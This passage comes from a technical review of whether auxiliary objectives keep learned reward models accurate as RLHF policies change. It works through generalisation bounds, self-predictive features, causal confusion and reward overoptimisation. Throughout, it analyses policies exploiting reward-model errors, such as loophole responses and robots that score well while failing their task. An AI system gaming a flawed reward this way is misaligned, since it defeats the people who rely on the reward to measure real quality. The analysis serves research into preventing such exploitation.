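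This result is encouraging for label-free adaptation, but it measures policy return on a narrow task. Wu and Choudhury did not report the reward model's accuracy on fresh samples. They also gave DIAL's reward model extra training on the old preferences after every pass, and did not run a control with this training but without the critic. The lower bound also applies here, because the critic compares single responses. Half of the old responses are preferred, while the share of good new responses rises as the policy improves. Perfect alignment would therefore give some good new responses the features of rejected old ones. The alignment loss had a weight of only 0.01, which may have kept the match loose enough to avoid this.

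### Prediction does not require alignment

Sun and colleagues chose rotation prediction specifically to align their domains, but the auxiliary objectives in REED and GRM are not designed to align old and new features. REED's next-state prediction trains an encoder to represent whatever determines the next state. If a robot used to crawl and now runs, the encoder has to distinguish the two to predict well, because the same motor command has different effects. GRM's text-generation objective can likewise separate old outputs from new ones.

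The lower bound of Zhao and colleagues restricts the joint error only when the features differ less than the labels, so it does not apply to features that separate old from new behaviour. But such features also make the divergence large. If a reward head perfectly separates the two policies' responses, the divergence reaches 1 and the Ben-David bound gives no guarantee. The reward model may still be accurate, because the bound describes the worst reward head that fits the old labels, and training may find a much better one.

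Any theoretical support for a predictive objective has to come through $\lambda^*$ or $\eta$. If the same information determines both the next state and quality, the encoder will keep it, and a single head could serve both policies. But if quality depends on something that does not affect the prediction, the objective does not train the encoder to keep it. The bounds take $\lambda^*$ as given and do not connect it to any particular auxiliary task.

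*An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella, 2026) does connect tasks to each other. It derives the generalisation error of linear networks trained on several tasks at once, to leading order in the learning rate. The benefit of training on them together depends on how strongly the tasks correlate and how noisy the labels are. This could help explain why REED learns more from each label. Explaining anchoring would also require showing that the correlation between prediction and quality persists when the policy changes.

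### When the optimiser chooses the target

Domain adaptation bounds compare a source with a given target. They hold for any target, including the policy at the end of training, but a developer who measures the terms for the current policy does not learn their values for a later one. Training also selects responses that the reward model scores highly, so the later policy is not an arbitrary target.

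Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derived a bound for this setting. For rewards between 0 and 1, the difference between the average learned reward and the average true reward under a policy $\pi$ is at most

$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\ \sqrt{L_{\text{train}}}$$

where $L_{\text{train}}$ is the mean squared error of the reward model on its training distribution, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. The training data must cover every response that the policy can write.

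The loophole example shows that the bound can be almost exact for a policy that optimises the score, even if it is much too high for an arbitrary shift. Suppose we rescale the scores so that the reward model overrates the loophole by 1, and reduce $\beta$ to match. The loophole makes up 1% of old responses, so $L_{\text{train}}$ is 0.01 and its square root is 0.1. When training raises the loophole's share to 60%, $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ is about 6, so the bound is 0.6, and the actual mean error is also 0.6. If the policy had instead moved the same amount of probability onto a different 1% of responses, which the reward model scored correctly, the bound would still be 0.6 but the mean error would be only 0.004.

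Tang and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for policies that developers select using evaluation data, such as by choosing the best of several checkpoints. Selection adds a penalty to the sampling error, while coverage and $L_{\text{train}}$ still limit the reward error. Neither version directly supports anchoring. The divergence is between responses, not features, so no encoder can reduce it. An auxiliary task could improve the bound only by making the reward more accurate on the training distribution. Developers also can't normally observe $L_{\text{train}}$, because preference labels show which response is better but not its true reward.

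*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear reward models. It proves that if the data meet a condition on feature coverage, the policy's generalisation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. An encoder could make that condition easier or harder to meet, but the theorem assumes the condition holds and does not show that an auxiliary loss would produce it.

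### Measuring the best joint error

To apply the Ben-David bound to a reward model, a developer would have to measure $\lambda^*$ for its encoder. One way is to freeze the encoder, collect labels on the current policy's responses, and train a single new reward head on the old and new labels together. The sum of the head's errors on held-out data from each policy probably slightly overestimates $\lambda^*$, because training may not find the best head. Repeating this at several points during policy training, with encoders trained with and without the auxiliary objective, would show whether the objective keeps $\lambda^*$ low.

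Training a second head on only the new labels would help explain a high value. If this head is accurate but the joint one is not, the encoder has kept the relevant information, but the relationship between that information and quality has changed. If neither is accurate, the encoder has probably lost the information. Johansson and colleagues ran a comparable test on their digit classifiers. Even when the original heads did badly, heads refitted to target labels were almost as accurate as networks trained entirely on the target, so the aligned features had kept most of the information needed to classify the digits.

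Measuring $\lambda^*$ requires more new labels than checking accuracy on fresh samples, because it involves training heads as well as testing them. For a single policy, the accuracy check is also more direct. Measuring $\lambda^*$ would be worthwhile as research, to find out whether an auxiliary objective keeps it low across many policies and tasks. Neither Metcalf and colleagues, for REED, nor Yang and colleagues, for GRM, reported it.

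## Whether features that predict dynamics contain what the reward depends on

A predictive objective can keep the best joint error low only if the features needed for prediction also contain what people judge. Theory describes fairly exactly which features self-prediction favours. Many reinforcement learning experiments have tested auxiliary losses, but mostly in agents that receive the true reward.

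### What self-prediction learns

Self-prediction means predicting the next state's features, as REED does. Because giving every state the same features is a trivial solution, it is not obvious why training ever produces anything useful. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the answer for an idealised case. Their analysis uses the transition matrix $P^\pi$, whose entries are the probabilities that policy $\pi$ leads from one state to another in a single step. It makes these assumptions:

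- The policy is fixed, and each of a finite number of states has its own separate input.
- The training transitions start from every state equally often.
- The encoder and predictor are linear, and the features start out orthonormal, meaning uncorrelated and equal in size.
- The predictor is always the best one for the current features, the target has a stop-gradient, and the training steps are very small.
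- For the main result, $P^\pi$ is symmetric, so the policy moves from one state to another as often as it moves back.

The argument is easiest to follow with a single feature. Let $\phi$ be the list of its values in all the states, scaled to length 1. The best predictor multiplies the feature by $\lambda=\phi^\top P^\pi\phi$. Up to a constant factor, training then changes the feature at the rate

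$$\dot\phi=\lambda\,(P^\pi\phi-\lambda\phi)$$

This change is at right angles to $\phi$, because $\phi^\top\dot\phi=\lambda(\lambda-\lambda)=0$. The feature can therefore rotate but not shrink to zero. With several features, the same reasoning shows that they keep their lengths and the angles between them, so they cannot all become the same. For a symmetric matrix, the rotation also has a direction:

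$$\frac{d}{dt}\lambda^2=4\lambda^2\big(\|P^\pi\phi\|^2-\lambda^2\big)\ \ge\ 0$$

Training never lowers $\lambda^2$, which measures how well the feature predicts its own next value. $\lambda^2$ is highest when $\phi$ is the leading eigenvector of $P^\pi$. An eigenvector assigns each state a value such that the expected value after one step of the policy is the current value times a constant, the eigenvalue. With $k$ features, the corresponding total is highest when they span the $k$ eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. Self-prediction therefore favours whatever persists or changes in a regular way.

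Training may not reach this maximum. Tang and colleagues give an example with two states in which a feature that starts near the lower eigenvector never reaches the top one. Real transition matrices are also rarely symmetric. For example, a robot falls over more easily than it gets up. In simulations with random asymmetric matrices, the total still rose a lot, though not always steadily or to its maximum.

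The features depend on the policy because $P^\pi$ does. Predicting from both the state and the action, as REED does, reduces this dependence. Tang and colleagues show that if each action has its own encoder and predictor, the matrix for always taking that action replaces $P^\pi$, regardless of the policy. The policy still affects how often each state appears in the training data, but their analysis assumes that all states appear equally often.

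### A door and a lamp

Suppose an environment has a door that is open or closed and a lamp that is on or off. At each step, the door keeps its state with probability 0.95, and the lamp is set to on or off at random. If the door's states have the values 1 and −1, its expected next value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 times its current value, so its eigenvalue is 0.9. The lamp's next state doesn't depend on its current one, so its eigenvalue is 0.

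The combined system has four states and four eigenvectors. The first is constant across states and has eigenvalue 1. The others are the door (eigenvalue 0.9), the lamp (0) and their product (0). The constant ranks first but carries no information, so suppose the encoder removes it by subtracting each feature's average. If the encoder then has room for only one feature, self-prediction selects the door. If people prefer the lamp to be on, a reward head that reads only this feature predicts their preference no better than chance.

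Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) proved a general version in *When does Self-Prediction help?*. They combine a process that determines the reward with an independent one that doesn't, which they call a distraction. If the distraction has enough eigenvalues larger than those of the reward process, the encoder represents only the distraction's patterns. The best estimate of the reward from those features is then the average reward, which is the same for every state.

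A change of policy can reverse the ranking. Suppose people care about the door instead, and the reward head has learned to use the door feature. A new policy starts opening and closing the door at random and leaves the lamp alone. The lamp's state now persists, so an encoder that keeps training on self-prediction may replace the door feature with a lamp feature, which the unchanged reward head would treat as the door. Updating the representation on the current policy's behaviour can therefore damage a reward that was correct. Including the action in the prediction would help here, because the encoder could then learn what each action does to the door.

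The reward loss can also preserve the right feature. Suppose the encoder has one feature of unit variance and minimises the squared error of a linear reward head plus $\mu$ times the prediction error, and the reward again depends on the lamp. If the feature is the door, the reward error is 1 and the prediction error is $1-0.9^2=0.19$. If it is the lamp, the reward error is 0 and the prediction error is 1. The lamp gives the lower total when

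$$\mu<1+0.19\mu,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mu<1.23$$

Mixing the two never does better than using the better one alone. The calculation assumes there are enough labels to measure the reward error accurately. With only a few dozen labels, the reward loss would be much less reliable.

An encoder with room for two features avoids the conflict, because it can store the door for prediction and the lamp for the reward without raising either loss. REED's encoder for the walker has such spare capacity, since its prediction loss leaves most directions free. But the encoder would then represent the lamp only because of the labels. The auxiliary objective would not harm the reward, but it would not help keep it valid as the policy changes either.

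### What other objectives keep and discard

Other auxiliary objectives favour different information. The last column of the table applies when the reward depends on the lamp, the encoder has room for both factors and the agent's actions affect neither.

| Objective | Features it favours | What it may discard | The lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next state's features | What persists or changes regularly | What changes unpredictably | No reason to keep it |
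| Predicting the next observation | What predicts large parts of the observation | Unpredictable or visually small details | No reason to keep it |
| Reconstructing the current observation | Large parts of the observation | Visually small details | Kept |
| Inverse dynamics | What the agent's actions change | Whatever moves or changes on its own | No reason to keep it |
| Contrasting altered copies of images | What tells images apart | Details that the alterations change | Kept if it helps tell images apart |
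| Predicting reward and next features | Reward and what predicts later reward | What the given reward ignores | Kept if the reward labels are right |

Inverse dynamics, the task of identifying the action taken between two states, is useful when most of the scene stays still. In *Learning Design and Construction with Varying-Sized Materials via Prioritized Memory Resets*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2022) chose it for a robot that builds bridges by moving one block at a time. They expected forward prediction to harm the features because successive states are nearly identical. REED's cosine version had the same problem with slow robot arms. Inverse dynamics suits bridge-building because success depends on the blocks the robot moves. It would suit a delivery robot less well, because a model can identify the robot's own actions without representing a pedestrian who steps in front of it.

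Reward-aware abstractions account for the reward as well as the dynamics. Two states are bisimilar if each action gives the same reward in both and leads to bisimilar states with the same probabilities. Bisimulation metrics turn this into a distance that an encoder can learn to reproduce. DeepMDP (2019) instead trains the features to predict both the reward and the next features. Either approach would keep the lamp in the features if people care about it, and could drop the door.

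Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result. Suppose that, for every state and action, the features determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the next features. Then for any policy that acts on those features, some function of them gives the policy's true value (its expected total future reward). This guarantee still holds when the policy changes, so it is the closest match in this literature to what anchoring needs.

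However, the theorem requires the features to determine the true reward everywhere, including in states that nobody has labelled. Features that encode only the door perfectly meet the condition on dynamics but not the one on reward. Using a learned reward instead would not help, because the features would then preserve whatever that reward depends on, even if it is wrong. If the learned reward depended on the door instead of the lamp, an encoder trained on bisimulation could discard the lamp without penalty, and would then lose the information needed to correct the error.

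### Do auxiliary losses help agents?

Auxiliary losses became popular in reinforcement learning because rewards are often too rare to train a large encoder. UNREAL, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016), had a second head that predicted the next reward from recent observations and served only to shape the features. CURL later added a contrastive loss that matches two altered copies of the same image. SPR, from which REED takes its prediction task, used self-prediction.

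These methods often changed several things at once; CURL, for example, also trains the agent on altered images. Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, separated the effects by altering the images in the same way with and without the auxiliary losses. They tested 19 self-supervised variants on six simulated control tasks, with ten runs of 100,000 steps each. The variants included next-state prediction, inverse dynamics, reward prediction, reconstruction and several contrastive methods.

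Eleven of the 19 failed to improve on the baseline, and some did worse than an agent trained without altered images. None beat the two methods that relied only on well-chosen alterations. An automatic search for the best weighted combination of losses helped, but the best one still scored below one of those two methods.

The ranking changed in other environments. On seven Atari games, with 20 runs each, altering the images did not help, and only reconstruction clearly improved the agent. On a real robot arm that had to reach a target, simple image alterations without any auxiliary loss did best. Li and colleagues conclude that no single loss works everywhere. This also matters for REED, because a control with altered images produced a substantial part of REED's gain.

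Voelcker and colleagues had more success with auxiliary losses and tested what the features contain. They trained agents on five small games modelled on Atari, with 30 runs each, and compared self-prediction with predicting the next observation. They trained the encoder either with both the auxiliary loss and the agent's own loss, or with the auxiliary loss alone, in which case the agent had to use whatever features that loss produced.

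When both losses trained the encoder, adding an auxiliary loss never hurt and often helped, and self-prediction worked better than observation prediction in three of the five games. When the auxiliary loss alone trained the encoder, observation prediction was clearly better, and self-prediction failed to learn anything relevant in several games. Bayesian REX's self-supervised tasks likewise could not replace the ranking loss in some games. Self-prediction seems to help when added to a loss that identifies the relevant features, but it seems to work poorly as a replacement for that loss.

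Voelcker and colleagues' theory offers an explanation. If the reward depends on few enough eigenvectors, features that represent the value exactly can satisfy both self-prediction and the agent's own loss. Observation prediction can rule out such features when the encoder is small. But they did not prove that joint training finds these features, and they too assume a fixed policy.

They then added distractions to the images. With random noise, which has no pattern to predict, self-prediction had a small advantage in some games. The harder test added two copies of another game, played at random, as extra image channels. Like the door, these distractions follow regular rules. They stopped the agents from learning at all in several cases, and no loss had a clear advantage.

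### MR.Q and later agents

The strongest recent evidence for predictive features comes from MR.Q, the agent that Fujimoto and colleagues built on their theory. Its encoder learns to predict the next state's features, the reward and whether the episode ends. Its policy and value function learn from these features, but their losses do not change the encoder. With one set of hyperparameters, MR.Q was competitive with specialised methods across 118 environments, including robots and Atari games.

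Removing all three predictive losses and training the encoder through the value function instead lowered performance on every benchmark. The average drop was 190 points out of a possible 1,000 on control tasks with numerical state readings as input, and 70 points on the same tasks with images as input. On Atari, the average drop was 0.78 on a scale where 1 is the gap between random and human play.

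Another variant made the prediction target depend on the policy's next action. REED avoids this dependence by encoding states separately. The variant performed worse than REED, by 150 points with state readings and 50 with images, which supports using a target that doesn't change with the policy.

Because the full ablation removes reward prediction together with dynamics prediction, it does not show which one matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (2026) separates them on a single task, keeping a spacecraft correctly oriented. The figures are returns, with the spread between runs:

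| Losses used to train MR.Q's encoder | Return |
|---|---|
| None | 2,987 ± 277 |
| Dynamics and termination | 10,455 ± 212 |
| Reward and termination | 10,630 ± 193 |
| All three | 10,492 ± 181 |

Here, features learned without any reward signal contained everything the agent needed, as expected if the reward depends mainly on orientation and rotation, which also determine the next state. But reward prediction alone did just as well, so dynamics prediction added nothing once the encoder had a reward signal at every step. Dynamics prediction could help more when a reward model is trained on a few hundred comparisons, because the model has much less to learn from.

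Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained MR.Q on many tasks at once. MR.Q matched or beat Newt, an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment, in all ten groups of tasks, which they attribute to the predictive features. But a control without an encoder also matched or beat Newt in all four groups where they tested it, which weakens their argument. Comparing MR.Q with this control is more informative, and MR.Q did better in three of the four groups.

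Other recent results are similarly mixed. In *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026), an agent for 28 control tasks combines self-prediction with observation prediction and short-term value prediction. Removing any of the three lowered performance, and removing self-prediction lowered it most. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) found self-prediction crucial in some environments and harmful in others, and suggests it helps mainly when the reward carries little information.

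*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) is more relevant to what the features contain, because its agents learn features without a reward and receive a task later. On all three of its expert datasets, prediction worked best when combined with a penalty that keeps the features orthogonal. The conditions that prevent collapse in theory hold only approximately in real networks, so such a penalty may help preserve information that a later reward depends on.

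### Why a good agent's features may not suit a reward model

These experiments measure how much true reward an agent earns, which depends on how well it estimates value. Value is easier to estimate than reward. Voelcker and colleagues note that, for a fixed policy, the value function combines the same eigenvectors as the reward, but the weight of a component with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount per step.

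Suppose the reward is the sum of the door and the lamp, each worth 1 or −1, and $\gamma=0.99$. The door's weight in the value function is $1/(1-0.99\times0.9)$, or about 9.2, while the lamp's is still 1. An encoder that discards the lamp loses only about 1% of the variance in value but half of the variance in reward. Self-prediction's bias towards persistent features therefore suits an agent much better than it suits a reward model.

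An agent that receives the true reward can also correct itself when a feature stops predicting reward after the policy changes, because it updates its value function on the new rewards. A reward model that gets no new labels can't make this correction. The agent experiments show that predictive features can speed up learning and often contain what a task needs, but they do not measure whether a fixed reward head stays accurate on those features.

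### Causal confusion in learned rewards

Even when the encoder keeps the right information, the reward head may use something else. A model that relies on a feature that merely correlates with the correct answer in its training data suffers from causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion when it affects a learned reward. The paper gives a related example from the video game CoinRun, where agents learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

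Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons, which a program labelled by the true reward, then froze each model and trained new policies on it for a million steps. This is the retraining test, with far more labels than in REED's experiments. The results are averages over three runs:

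| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's test accuracy | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success, trained on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success, trained on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned reward of the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward of the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

In every task, the learned reward gave a higher score to the worse policy, so the failures were not due to poor policy training. The reaching arm folded up and spun far faster than anything in the training data, where speed correlated slightly with reward. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model had learned to reward lowering the signed distance from spoon to mouth instead of bringing it to zero, and this distance becomes negative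 behind the mouth.

Tien and colleagues then removed features that play no part in the true reward, such as the reaching arm's joint angles and speeds. Success improved greatly, almost in proportion to the number of features removed. Removing features did not help with feeding, because the true reward depends on the distance from spoon to mouth and the model had learned the wrong function of that distance.

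Leaving information out of the reward model's input was just as harmful. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, success fell from 97% to 4% when the reward model could not observe the food. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained with the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it could not observe the food either. A reward model can therefore need information that a good policy does not, which is another reason for caution about using features that work well for agents in reward models.

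### Would a dynamics loss remove confusing features?

Tien and colleagues include no dynamics loss in their main experiments, but the failures they describe suggest that adding one would probably strengthen the confusion for the reaching arm. Joint angles and speeds are among the best predictors of where an arm will be next, so an encoder trained on dynamics has to keep them. An encoder trained on inverse dynamics would keep them too, because the robot's action can be inferred from them. In CoinRun, the agent's horizontal position is similarly useful for prediction.

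Correlation between the door and the lamp makes this worse. Suppose people still care only about the lamp, but the door and the lamp match in 95% of the labelled examples, a correlation of 0.9. Reading the door now leaves a reward error of only $1-0.9^2=0.19$. If the encoder can keep only one of the two, the door gives the lower total loss once the weight $\mu$ on prediction exceeds 0.23, compared with 1.23 when there was no correlation. A weight between these values, which was harmless before, would now select the wrong feature. If the new policy's behaviour breaks the correlation, the reward head can no longer reliably infer the lamp's state from the door.

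Self-supervised training on the new policy's behaviour would give the feeding robot's encoder many examples of a spoon behind the head. The encoder could learn to represent those positions well, but it couldn't learn from the dynamics that they are bad. A dynamics loss also couldn't recover information about unobserved food, unless the food affected something that the model can observe.

A dynamics loss should be more useful against confusing features that are hard to predict, such as flickering light in the background of a video. Encoding these features does not help reduce a self-prediction loss, which is consistent with the small advantage Voelcker and colleagues found for self-prediction under random noise. A dynamics loss might also help a reward model learn complicated physical events. The scratching reward failed even with more data, a larger network and no irrelevant inputs, but improved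 greatly once the model was given a signal that a scratch had occurred. Contact with the arm affects how the robot moves, so predicting dynamics could make part of that signal easier to learn.

Tien and colleagues released their code and data, so adding REED's loss to their reward models would be a practical experiment. The reaching and feeding tasks would test whether the loss strengthens misleading features, and the scratching task would test whether it helps with complex features. Varying the number of irrelevant inputs would show how many it takes for the harm to outweigh the benefit.

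A developer who already knows which quantities matter could train the encoder to keep them. For agents that plan with a learned model of the world, *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) adds a linear head for each quantity that decides success. It trains the same head on the encoder's features and on the features the model predicts, so that both hold the quantity in the same form. For the feeding robot, the quantities might be the distance from spoon to mouth and the amount of food on the spoon, which a simulator can supply for every step. For a language model's answers, one quantity would be whether the claims are true, and measuring that usually requires human judgement, which the auxiliary objective was meant to reduce the need for.

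## Whether an optimising policy can exploit an anchored reward

Even if an encoder keeps the right information, the reward model will still score some behaviour wrongly, and training pushes the policy towards behaviour the model scores too highly. An auxiliary objective may make those errors smaller, but how much this helps depends on which errors remain and how hard the policy optimises.

### Low error can go with high regret

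Ackermann and colleagues list Fluri and colleagues (2025) among those who had already traced overoptimisation to distribution shift. Regret is the true reward a policy loses by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. A short calculation shows why regret can be high even when the average error is low.

Let the true reward lie between 0 and 1, let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's mean absolute error on its training data, and let $p$ be the share of those data taken up by the rarest possible response. The errors on any two responses can then add up to at most $\varepsilon/p$. A policy that always gives the highest-scoring response picks a worse one only if the errors on that response and on the best one cover the difference in quality, so

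$$\text{regret}\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{p}$$

If the data cover every response, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But the error must be smaller than $p$, the probability of the least likely response, which is tiny for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible responses of 20 tokens, so $p$ is at most $10^{-94}$. At any realistic error, the policy can still have the maximum possible regret. For example, suppose a worthless response makes up 0.1% of the data, and a reward model scores it at 2 and everything else correctly. The mean error is only 0.002, but the policy that maximises this score always gives the worthless response.

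An average also doesn't show whether the errors fall on the high-scoring responses that a policy learns to write. McKinney and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues, whose reward model became worse at predicting people's choices between responses as it scored those responses higher.

### How the exponential tilt amplifies errors

With a KL penalty, the policy follows the exponential tilt with temperature $\beta$ instead of always giving the highest-scoring response. Higuchi and colleagues worked out how the reward model's errors affect such a policy.

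Write $e=\hat r-r$ for the error, and consider a path of policies

$$\pi_t\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{(r+te)/\beta},\qquad 0\le t\le1$$

The path starts at the policy tilted by the true reward and ends at the one tilted by the learned reward. Differentiating the average true reward along it gives a covariance divided by $\beta$, so the total change is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]=\frac1\beta\int_0^1\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(r,e)\,dt$$

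A constant error does no harm because its covariance with the reward is zero. An error does harm when it favours worse behaviour, and the harm depends on how common that behaviour is under the tilted policies, not under the reference policy. Higuchi and colleagues bound the change by the size of the error on the reweighted training data, multiplied by $1/\beta$ and by a coverage factor. The coverage factor is large if the policies on the path often do things that the reweighted data rarely contain.

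They then calculated the error for the Gaussian single-index model. The input is a list of random numbers, and the true reward depends only on a weighted sum of them, whose weights define one hidden direction in the input space. A two-layer network has to find this direction and then learn how the reward varies along it. For a reward with an ordinary rounded peak, halving $\beta$ multiplies the part of the bound from imperfect features by about 3.4 and the part from limited data by about 2.6. Offsetting the second increase would take 45 times as many samples. These figures leave out any worsening of the coverage factor, but they describe an upper bound, so the actual error may grow more slowly.

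That calculation gives each training example a weight based on its true, slightly noisy reward. In practice, the weights would have to come from an imperfect learned reward, or proxy. The proxy may put most of the weight on a narrow region it happens to score highly, and the bound then grows much faster as $\beta$ falls. If the proxy and the true reward together depend on ten directions, halving $\beta$ can multiply the feature part by as much as 64. An imperfect proxy therefore narrows the range of temperatures at which the bound guarantees a small loss.

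Better features widen that range if coverage stays the same. This is the most direct theoretical support for anchoring against an optimising policy. But the inputs in this model are spread equally in every direction, so unlabelled inputs give no information about which direction the reward depends on, and the network has to learn it from the labels. A self-supervised task would help only where the structure of the data is informative about what people value.

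### What partial anchoring buys

The loophole example shows what happens if anchoring reduces an error without removing it. When the loophole makes up 1% of the reference policy's responses and the reward model over-scores it by $\Delta$, its share after training is

$$\frac{0.01\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{0.99+0.01\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}$$

With $\beta=1$, cutting the over-scoring from 5 to 3 lowers the loophole's share of responses from 60% to 17%. Halving $\beta$ then raises it to 80%. The loophole makes up more than half of responses once $\beta$ falls below about $\Delta/4.6$, which is 1.09 before anchoring and 0.65 after it. Anchoring therefore lets a developer optimise somewhat harder, but the loophole dominates again if they lower $\beta$ past the new threshold.

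In that example, all responses were equally good, so training could only make things worse. The outcome can be quite different if there are better responses to find. In a new example, another 1% of responses are truly worth 4, and the reward model scores them correctly. The table gives the loophole's share in the original example and the average true reward in the new one.

| Over-scoring | $\beta$ | Loophole's share, original example | True reward, with better responses available |
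|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 99.6% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1 | 17% | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 80% | 3.42 |

When the learned reward over-scores the loophole by 5, the loophole outranks the better responses, so stronger optimisation lowers the true reward. Reducing the over-scoring to 3 ranks the better responses above the loophole, and stronger optimisation then raises the true reward. Partial anchoring can therefore be enough if it lowers every loophole's score below that of the best behaviour the policy can reach. This becomes harder as the policy improves and runs out of better behaviour to find.

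### Errors that training never reaches

The exponential tilt describes a policy that has trained to its optimum. Real training stops earlier, and this can protect the policy from very rare loopholes. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed policy-gradient methods such as PPO, in which each response influences the update in proportion to its current probability. In their simplest case, the policy's internal score (logit) for a response $y$ grows at the rate

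$$\pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]\big)$$

Training initially reinforces a loophole that appears in one in a million of the policy's responses 10,000 times more weakly than one that appears in 1% of them. Shang and colleagues proved that if two rewards differ only on rare enough responses, they produce nearly the same policy for any fixed length of training. But those responses must become exponentially rarer as training gets longer. In the theorem's units, with features of length 1, each extra unit of training time divides their maximum allowed probability by about 22,000. The proof assumes a linear policy, a single prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty.

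Some reward model errors help training. A policy can get stuck on a mediocre response that it produces often, because training reinforces that response more strongly than a better but rarer one. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response as bad keeps the policy from getting stuck there.

Accuracy treats all these errors alike, which may be why it poorly predicts how much a policy improves. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models and measured the policies' improvement using another reward model as the gold standard. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A revised measure that ignored errors they expected to be harmless usually correlated better, but it did not exceed 0.4 either.

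How much a reward model's scores vary also affects how fast the policy improves. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, a reward model at the first level can improve the policy far more slowly than one at the second, because its scores hardly vary across the policy's responses. An auxiliary loss that makes the features of different responses more alike may also bring their scores closer together. The loss could therefore lower policy return, or raise it if it spreads the scores out instead, without changing how the reward model ranks behaviour.

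### Errors that the auxiliary task leaves open

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, when policies can vary continuously, two reward functions rank some pair of policies in opposite ways unless they order all policies identically or one of them rates all policies the same. Skalse and colleagues had obtained this result earlier for rewards. A learned reward that treats as equal some policies that the true reward distinguishes will therefore also prefer the worse of some other two, unless it rates all policies the same.

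The proof compares the two reward functions' directions of steepest improvement at each policy. If the directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other. If they agree at every policy, the two functions must order all policies the same way. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and holds even among nearly optimal policies. An auxiliary loss therefore cannot rule out exploitation unless it makes the learned reward order policies exactly right. But the theorem sets no minimum size for the disagreement, so an anchored reward might be exploitable only in ways that hardly matter.

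The disagreement may be large in features that the auxiliary task does not constrain. REED's prediction loss for the walker constrains at most five of the 256 directions in feature space. If the reward head's errors were spread evenly over all 256, removing the errors in those five would reduce the largest possible over-scoring, for features of a given size, by only 1%. The five directions may be the ones that matter most in practice, however, and physics limits which features the walker can produce.

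Brown and colleagues' Beam Rider result showed that a policy can exploit a reward trained with auxiliary tasks. The more specific explanation, that the error lay in directions the tasks did not constrain, remains an argument that the result does not establish.

### A policy that narrows its own data

As a policy improves, it tends to repeat what works, and the data it produces become less varied. In McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment, the segments compared in a short reward-learning run covered the whole range from poor to good running, while most of those in a run eight times as long showed good running. Rewards from the longer runs also trained new agents worse, on average over ten runs at each length with five new agents per reward.

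An auxiliary task trained on the same narrow data could fail in a similar way. If a policy always leaves a door open, the door's state no longer varies, and an encoder trained only on recent behaviour may stop representing it. The reward head then cannot penalise a later policy for closing the door. REED reduces this risk by training on all the experience collected so far, although Metcalf and colleagues found that its prediction task could still overfit. The evidence demonstrates harm from narrow preference data and from overfitting the auxiliary task. A policy that causes this overfitting by narrowing its own data, and then exploits the result, is still hypothetical.

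### Pseudo-labels that confirm mistakes

R2M, the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, labels its own training pairs by taking the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. This helps against small random errors, since a wide gap in scores is less likely to be due to chance. But it also selects the responses that the reward model over-scores most.

In the original loophole example, 17% of responses still used the loophole after anchoring. If the policy writes four responses to each prompt, about half of the groups contain at least one that uses the loophole. In nearly all of those groups, a loophole response scores highest, so self-labelling marks it as preferred. The Bradley–Terry loss then raises its score further, with a gradient proportional to $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$. This gradient is 4.7% of its maximum at the reduced gap of 3 and 0.7% at the original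 gap of 5. Self-labelling would therefore work against partial anchoring, and its push would be about seven times stronger after anchoring than before.

R2M's results are mostly gains, so its policies either avoided this problem or gained more elsewhere than they lost to it. Kumar and colleagues' experiment with rotated digits is still the clearest demonstration that self-training can fail under this kind of shift. The feedback loop is plausible for reward models, but it has been less clearly demonstrated there.

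### Influence over the learning process

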